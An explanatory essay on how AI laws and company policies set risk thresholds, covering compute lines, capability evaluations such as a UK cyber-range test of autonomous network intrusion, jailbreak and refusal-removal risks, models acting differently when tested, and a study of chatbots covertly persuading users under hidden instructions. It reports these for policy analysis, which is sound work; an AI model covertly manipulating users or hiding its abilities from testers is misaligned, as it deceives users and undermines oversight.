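The two-step design handles over-inclusion well. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, after which the requirements can end. The design does much less about under-inclusion, because nobody has to test a dangerous model below the threshold.

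### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to reduce the risk it targets.

Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B (2024) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (2023). By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations (180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens), and training the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Better data, better training methods and work done after the main training run can all make a model more capable while adding few operations to the total.

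Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If nobody can, there are no good grounds for choosing 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26. She would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or banks could cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler also accept that some risks fall as models improve, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, and they don't know whether this outweighs the risks that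 grow with capability.

The correlation between compute and risk falls quickly when the links between them are imperfect. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

They answer that Hooker's criticism misses what the threshold is for. A crude measure may be good enough for deciding which models to test, even though it is a bad basis for banning them, and the laws that Hooker criticises mostly use compute to decide which models to test. They also expect that if compute stops tracking risk, it will do so gradually, which would leave time to adjust.

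Defenders can add that the Falcon comparison spans two generations of models. According to *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the leading language models at any given time have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is the relevant comparison if the aim is to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears. Compute is much less useful for identifying later models with the same ability, which may come a year afterward from smaller developers with better methods.

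There are exceptions even within a generation. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months after Llama 3.1 405B and reported that it did better on most tests, yet only Meta's model was over the EU's threshold. So the reply rebuts the claim that compute is useless to regulators, but it doesn't answer the objection that a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it catches. To answer that objection, a law needs some way to cover models below its threshold.

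### The presumption in the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will.

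A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model could submit test results showing that the model is poor at programming, science and the other capabilities that concern the authorities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category and the provider must meet all the duties that apply to it.

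The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. A model counts as having a large reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The provider may ask the Commission to reconsider once six months have passed since the designation.

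The threshold determines who has the burden of proof. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to show that it is an exception, while the Commission has to notice a model below the threshold and justify designating it. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold compute but performed like models above it, so the power to designate such models protects people only if the Commission is watching closely. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology advances, without new legislation.

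In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. They add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as the main sign that a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to produce text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Providers may estimate compute from the model's dimensions or from hardware use, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

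People disagree about what to include in the total. The Act's preamble includes the main training run, the production of artificial training data and later fine-tuning (further training of the finished model for particular tasks). Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because scaling laws describe that run and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% for any large model they knew of. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since moved much more of their spending to the later stages.

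The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. Very few companies that adapt a model use close to either amount. The rule keeps thousands of small firms out of the category, but it also leaves out modifications that remove a model's refusals using little compute.

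### Compute lines in American law

The United States set the first government threshold for training compute in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they secured them, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

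California's Senate Bill 1047 came next and initially set its threshold at 10^26 operations alone. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version the legislature passed added the condition that a model's compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26.

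SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on it before releasing it and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on its assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

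The revenue condition protects small companies more directly than compute does, but a start-up that has raised 5 billion dollars from investors and sells nothing could train one of the most powerful models in the world and escape the heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports the worry that a sharp line gives companies a reason to stay just under it. That seems unlikely to matter much for the revenue line, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

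| Law or bill | Training compute | Further conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, and the Commission can designate smaller models | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
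| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending for the two upper tiers | Pending in Congress, since revised |

The European Commission can designate individual models that fall below its compute threshold, but SB 53 gives California officials no such power. A developer that matched the best models using only 5 × 10^25 operations of training compute would have no obligations under SB 53 until the legislature changed the law's definition of a frontier model.

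### The bills before Congress

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much regulation a covered model would face.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed test for which developers it covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes that version. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, however small the company. The next tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Those developers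 must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must have a licensed outside body continuously assess its precautions.

These tiers partly follow the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) argument that the trigger should be the company's characteristics rather than the model's, but compute still determines who is covered. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a "frontier model" that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and no federal official could restrict such a model on those grounds in any other way. Because the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 5 × 10^25, even if tests showed that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The regulator could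 raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would go further by requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". On Heim and Koessler's reasoning, compute alone would be a poor trigger for a requirement so strict. A harmless model just above a compute threshold would normally need only testing, but under a licensing law it would have to wait for permission. Licensing could still fit their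 two steps if regulators quickly cleared models whose tests showed nothing alarming.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier" AI and models without giving a numerical threshold. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Because test results would determine whether a model met those standards, a crude threshold for choosing which models to test would do less harm. Compute could also enter the law in another way. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, could order companies to limit how fast their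 models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them, and training compute is an obvious thing to limit.

### How many models the lines catch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Developers announced about two a month during 2024. If they had kept to that pace, the total would have passed 60 by December 2026. The actual total is probably higher, because the same computation costs less each year.

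Far fewer models have passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was among the first, and Epoch estimated that its training took several times that amount. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

All these counts rest on estimates, because most of the leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch infers it from evidence such as the size of a company's data centre, the length of a training run or the model's performance. Regulators can demand the figure and the records behind it, but everyone else can only roughly estimate a number that is supposed to be easy to verify.

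## The case for testing what a model can do

Training compute matters to regulators only as a clue to what a model can do. Supporters of capability thresholds would rather test what it can do directly. If people fear that a model could help someone break into a company's network, testers can give the model a network and see whether it gets in. In a capability evaluation, testers would have given DeepSeek-V3 the same tasks as its rivals above the EU's compute threshold.

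Testing also catches changes that require little computation. Training a model to stop refusing requests adds almost nothing to its compute total, but testers who retest the altered model will see the difference.

AI companies wrote the first of these thresholds themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twelve companies with such policies. The policies have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

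### From a feared attack to a safeguard

Suppose an AI developer worries that criminals will use its model to black out a city. It first writes down the steps they would take: choose a power company, find a way into its network, move from the office computers to the control systems, and switch off the supply. Then it asks what stops them today. If few gangs can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, the developer should set the capability threshold at that skill, and a model that can find such flaws by itself needs stronger safeguards.

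The company next needs an evaluation, meaning a task that a model is unlikely to complete without the ability in question. If the model completes it, the choice of safeguards depends on how criminals would carry out the attack. Filters, monitoring and identity checks can stop criminals who use the public version. But if they steal the model and remove its refusals, only good security around the stored copies would have helped.

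Every step in this reasoning can be wrong. Perhaps gangs leave power companies alone because blackouts wouldn't make them money, in which case a more skilful model changes little. Perhaps the test is easier than the real task. A score of 95% on a virology exam doesn't establish that a model can talk a beginner through laboratory work, where much of the difficulty may be manual. This is a reason to prefer tasks that resemble the feared act, even though they take far longer to build than an exam.

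METR's comparison also shows that companies using similar terms had made different commitments. Eight of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance in a test. That is low for an approach that relies on testing, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### How much ability is too much

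A description of the danger tells a company which ability to test, but not how much of it to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues would have the company work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

$$n \times u \times (1 - s) \le T$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, $u$ is how much the model raises each group's chance of success, $s$ is the share of misuse that safeguards stop, and $T$ is the largest number of extra successful attacks per year that the company accepts.

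Say 200 groups try each year and the company accepts one extra successful attack per century, so $T$ is 0.01. Without safeguards, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than one in 20,000. With safeguards that stop 95% of misuse, that limit rises to one in 1,000. The company then asks experts which abilities would give that much help, and sets its capability threshold just below them. This threshold marks the point at which the existing safeguards stop being enough.

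The inputs are very uncertain. If 2,000 groups try instead of 200, the permitted help without safeguards falls to one in 200,000. This is why Koessler and colleagues would not apply the risk limit directly to each release. A bad estimate of $n$ spoils the capability threshold just as badly, but the company makes that estimate earlier, when outsiders can still dispute it and no product launch depends on the answer. Once the company has a finished model to sell, it has a strong incentive to find the risk tolerable.

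### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls its top level "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

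GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level. It concluded on 1 September that the model had reached it, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as its most capable ever to go into broad use. The safeguards included stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

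So the "Critical" rating set conditions for the model's release but did not block it, which makes the quality of the safeguards decisive. According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityWeek, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyberattack-related jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping despite its rules), up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may ban the account long before the twentieth, but the calculation shows how much still depends on monitoring.

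Anthropic's best-known threshold concerns weapons of mass destruction. Under its 2025 wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic could then release the model only with a package of security measures and misuse filters called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need stronger safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

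Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. The notes on ASLs are now in an appendix. Safeguards therefore depend more on the argument Anthropic makes about a model's risks, and less on a level that sets them automatically.

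Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 text, a model reached the first level for cyberattacks if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards earlier. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, to protect models against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

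| Company | Example of a threshold | What follows | Precaution before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | A lower level, "High", with safeguards of its own |
| Anthropic (2025 wording) | Significantly helps someone with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of mass destruction | ASL-3 security and filters, then a follow-up assessment | Lighter safeguards only if the model is well short of the threshold |
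| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe extra harm | The company's strictest governance and safeguards | Tracked levels with earlier assessment |

OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of these to test, because a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. To apply Anthropic's, testers have to run trials that compare how well people do with and without the model. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the risk limit that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but no laboratory test can measure expected harm. Someone also has to estimate how many attackers there are and how well their victims can defend themselves, and thresholds closer to the harm itself depend more on such estimates.

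### Tiers in the EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the EU included company-defined thresholds in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to define risk tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

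Companies must make the tiers measurable and define them in terms of capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. Without this rule, a company could run out of thresholds just when its models became most dangerous. OpenAI, which signed the code, seems to have run out of thresholds for cybersecurity, since its Astra models have already reached the top level in its framework.

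A signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead if it isn't. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its evidence, including tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability. But the code does not specify where to set the tiers, so two companies could put equally capable models in different tiers and both comply, if each could justify its choice to the European Commission.

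### The UK test of OpenAI's Astra models

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack while testers watch. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, required 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's count. Zero Energy has no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

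*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy's network, which has separate Windows domains for the company's office, its network managers and its researchers. The network's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on each machine. Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. AISI told it only to take control of the research domain by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores the password.

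| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

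As well as running familiar attacks, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off throughout, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. This is the right way to test for a capability threshold, because the company has to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide how much protection the model needs, and because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals.

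Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, and in a real company somebody might have noticed an intruder active for 15 hours. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects password hashes in memory, because it worked badly in the simulation. This may have helped the models, whose target was a password hash. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which removed some ways in but left the models less to search.

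### Whether the result fits the "Critical" rating

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. The results bear mainly on one of OpenAI's criteria for that level, which is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this criterion.

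The test is good evidence for most of this, because the models received only a goal and found routes that nobody had prepared. The evidence is weakest for "from beginning to end", because the router mistake let the models skip the first stage. AISI treats them as having started with a foothold inside, and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Testing on a single network can't show that a model could break into "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI's own tests are more useful for judging this. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws by itself, escaped a browser's protective sandbox, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it.

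*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, gives a more mixed picture. On challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63% at the "Easy" level, 30% at "Medium" and 39% at "Hard", compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

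A critic of the rating could argue that the unsolved Elite challenges are the truly well-protected systems. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how well protected a system must be, or how many systems count as "many". Still, the rating seems justified, because two independent groups found a large jump in ability and the model got into a hardened network in 12 out of 12 attempts.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

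One success shows that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but Thesis9 notes AISI's warning that the model might have solved it with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A model can fail every run of a test by chance, even if it is capable of the task. If it succeeds in 5% of runs, testers who run it 12 times have about a 54% chance (0.95^12) of seeing no successes. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and at $168 a run would spend $16,800. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 runs without a success. At the same price, that would cost roughly $50,000, which a large AI company can easily afford.

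Testers may also fail to get the best out of a model, and paying for more runs does not fix this. If the model's tools are badly designed, 300 runs can all fail for the same reason. AISI expects that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the model could each improve on its results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It therefore describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

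Developers strengthen safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep a model on the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic tightened its protections against theft of the model and added filters that block a narrow range of questions about such weapons. If these measures were unnecessary, Anthropic did some extra security work and the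 filters blocked legitimate questions from a few biologists.

OpenAI's August announcement about Astra followed the same logic. OpenAI alerted the public on the basis of a "cannot rule out" finding, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

It is harder to say how wide the margin should be. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous at 80% on some test, and expects outsiders with better tools to add up to 15 points to the model's score within six months of release. The company should act once the model scores 65%. But the 15 points are a forecast, and recent forecasts have been too low. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts on a weakly defended network in April and 12 in 12 on a hardened one in November, and it has repeatedly revised its expectations upwards this year.

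A wide margin can also stop a threshold from distinguishing between models. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, two years of experience left Anthropic increasingly uncertain about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. If a company can never rule out the danger, it will apply the stronger safeguards to every new model. This may be acceptable for the few most advanced models, because their developers can pay for the safeguards and missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic.

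### Early access for the US government

In 2026, the US government began to use capability testing less openly. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

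Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies that have seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably agree to what the government requests.

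Critics' main objection is that nobody outside the government knows the criteria. The Information reported in November that officials would not release details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A developer therefore can't tell which ability would lead to a restriction, how large a margin to leave, or which safeguards would satisfy the officials.

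The Commerce Department could publish its threshold and reasonably keep its test tasks and detailed results secret. Detailed results could show attackers which methods work, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. Neither risk applies to the threshold. OpenAI has published what "Critical" means without publishing the attacks its model devised, and AISI described its network, its goal and its mistakes without releasing instructions for breaking into companies.

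Without published criteria, outsiders also can't tell whether a restriction is based on capability. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* mentions that Anthropic was in dispute with US defence officials over safeguards earlier in 2026. The June withdrawal may be unrelated to that dispute, but the government has published no threshold or test result that would let Anthropic's customers or competitors check.

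## Whether to assess a decision, a use, a model or a company

People who agree on how much harm is too much can still disagree about what to examine. An effect-based test applies to one decision about one person, while a use list applies to a system's purpose. Training-compute and capability thresholds apply to a model.

Each choice misses some risks. Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to individuals, so it offers little when a system slightly harms millions of people but seriously harms none. A list of uses only works if a system has a stated purpose, and a general-purpose assistant may not have one. The Astra models showed a dangerous ability when they took over AISI's simulated network, but an effect-based test would not apply because there was no victim and no decision. Model tests can miss harmful systems that lack dangerous abilities. For example, a test for cyberattack skills will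 not identify a crude scoring program that wrongly refuses loans.

### Assistants sold for everything

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises an assistant "for any office task" neither mentions recruitment nor rules it out.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material contradicts the exclusion. For example, an assistant would be high-risk if its terms forbid use in recruitment but the company's website carries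 a story about a customer whose staff used it to cut 300 applications to a shortlist of 20.

A provider can avoid this by excluding recruitment clearly and everywhere. An employer that then uses the assistant to shortlist applicants has changed the assistant's purpose and can become responsible for the provider's duties. That is fair to the provider, but an employer with 30 staff can't examine the data behind a general-purpose model. Shifting the duties also removes much of the economic case for a use list, which was that one developer could test a product for hundreds of buyers.

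This approach also depends heavily on the provider's wording. The Act separately classes predictable uses outside the intended purpose as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so shortlisting with the same assistant is an intended use if the provider's materials are vague, but misuse if they are strict. Still, the Commission's reading is better than letting a provider escape the list by describing its product vaguely.

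### Three exempt tools in a row

A law firm receives 500 applications and has time for 30 interviews. It uses three tools, each closely matching an example that the Commission exempts from the high-risk category. The firm then adds an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, to pass each tool's results to the next.

| Tool | Used alone | Linked by the agent |
|---|---|---|
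| CV organiser | Puts details from CVs into a searchable database | Sends every bar membership number to the credential check |
| Credential check | Confirms membership and flags problems for staff | Sends confirmed names straight to the scheduler |
| Interview scheduler | Books interviews with the people the recruiter has chosen | Offers the 30 places as soon as names arrive |

The check confirms 380 applicants on the first day. It flags the other 120, mostly people who qualified abroad, for staff to follow up. By the time staff have confirmed them, the scheduler has filled all 30 places. Applicants confirmed on the first day have about an 8% chance of an interview, and the other 120 have none. No tool scores or ranks anybody, and nobody at the firm decides to exclude lawyers who qualified abroad.

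Under the European Commission's draft, the firm could not rely on three separate exemptions. The draft treats several systems as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, including when an agent links them. Here the joint output determines who gets an interview, so the combination is high-risk. If a recruiter waited for all the checks, read the files and chose 30 people, the scheduler would only book their appointments, so it would be "genuinely separable" and could keep its exemption.

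A vendor that sells the three tools as a package has to comply as its provider. It is less clear who has to comply if the firm bought the tools from three vendors and linked them itself. None of the vendors intended the tools to select anyone, so the firm has probably become the provider by changing their purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a change of purpose makes a firm the provider.

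Parts that work together need to be assessed jointly, because otherwise a developer could split a ranking tool into three and have each part exempted. But it is hard to decide which parts to include, since almost every step in hiring affects the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that defined a decision as anything that could materially affect someone's access to a job or service. They argue that a business might have had to write an impact assessment merely for posting a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees it. The Commission's draft is narrower, since the combination must serve a listed purpose and materially influence an individual decision.

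### A slight push on millions of people

Assessing systems together does not help when the harm is spread across a population and each person is affected only slightly. A chatbot that nudged its users' political views might change the result of an election without harming any one voter much. Mike's argument about accumulated effects doesn't cover this case either, because he adds up small losses to the same person.

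Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of influence in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- The stealth group spent eight weeks with a chatbot under hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
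- The control group used the chatbot without those instructions.
- The single-conversation group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then analysed support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a fuller scale of attitudes, the stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

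One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely made the hidden argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the gap, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who encountered the argument moved by just 0.068 standard deviations. The stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

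None of the thresholds fits this campaign well. A one-in-100 chance of changing someone's vote is hardly a significant effect on that person, and the chatbot made no decision about anybody. Annex III lists AI intended to influence elections or voting. However, the European Commission requires a link to an election or referendum, so a campaign about basic income would probably not be covered if no vote was due. The Commission also excludes general recommendation systems that happen to show political content, though it accepts that they may affect opinions.

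Testing the model would not have helped much either, because the stealth and control groups used the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and differed only in the hidden instructions. A capability evaluation can measure how persuasive a model is when told to persuade. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and some models were more persuasive than others. Such scores are useful for comparing models, but they resemble the 21-point result. A regulator who used them to predict the effect of covert persuasion in daily use would have overestimated it about tenfold in this experiment.

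Even a one-percentage-point effect could matter when millions of people use a chatbot. Suppose 10 million voters use one before a referendum, half of them oppose the side its owner favours, and hidden instructions win over 1% of those opponents. The owner's side would gain 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. Across the experiment's confidence interval, however, the result ranges from a loss of 80,000 votes to a gain of 185,000.

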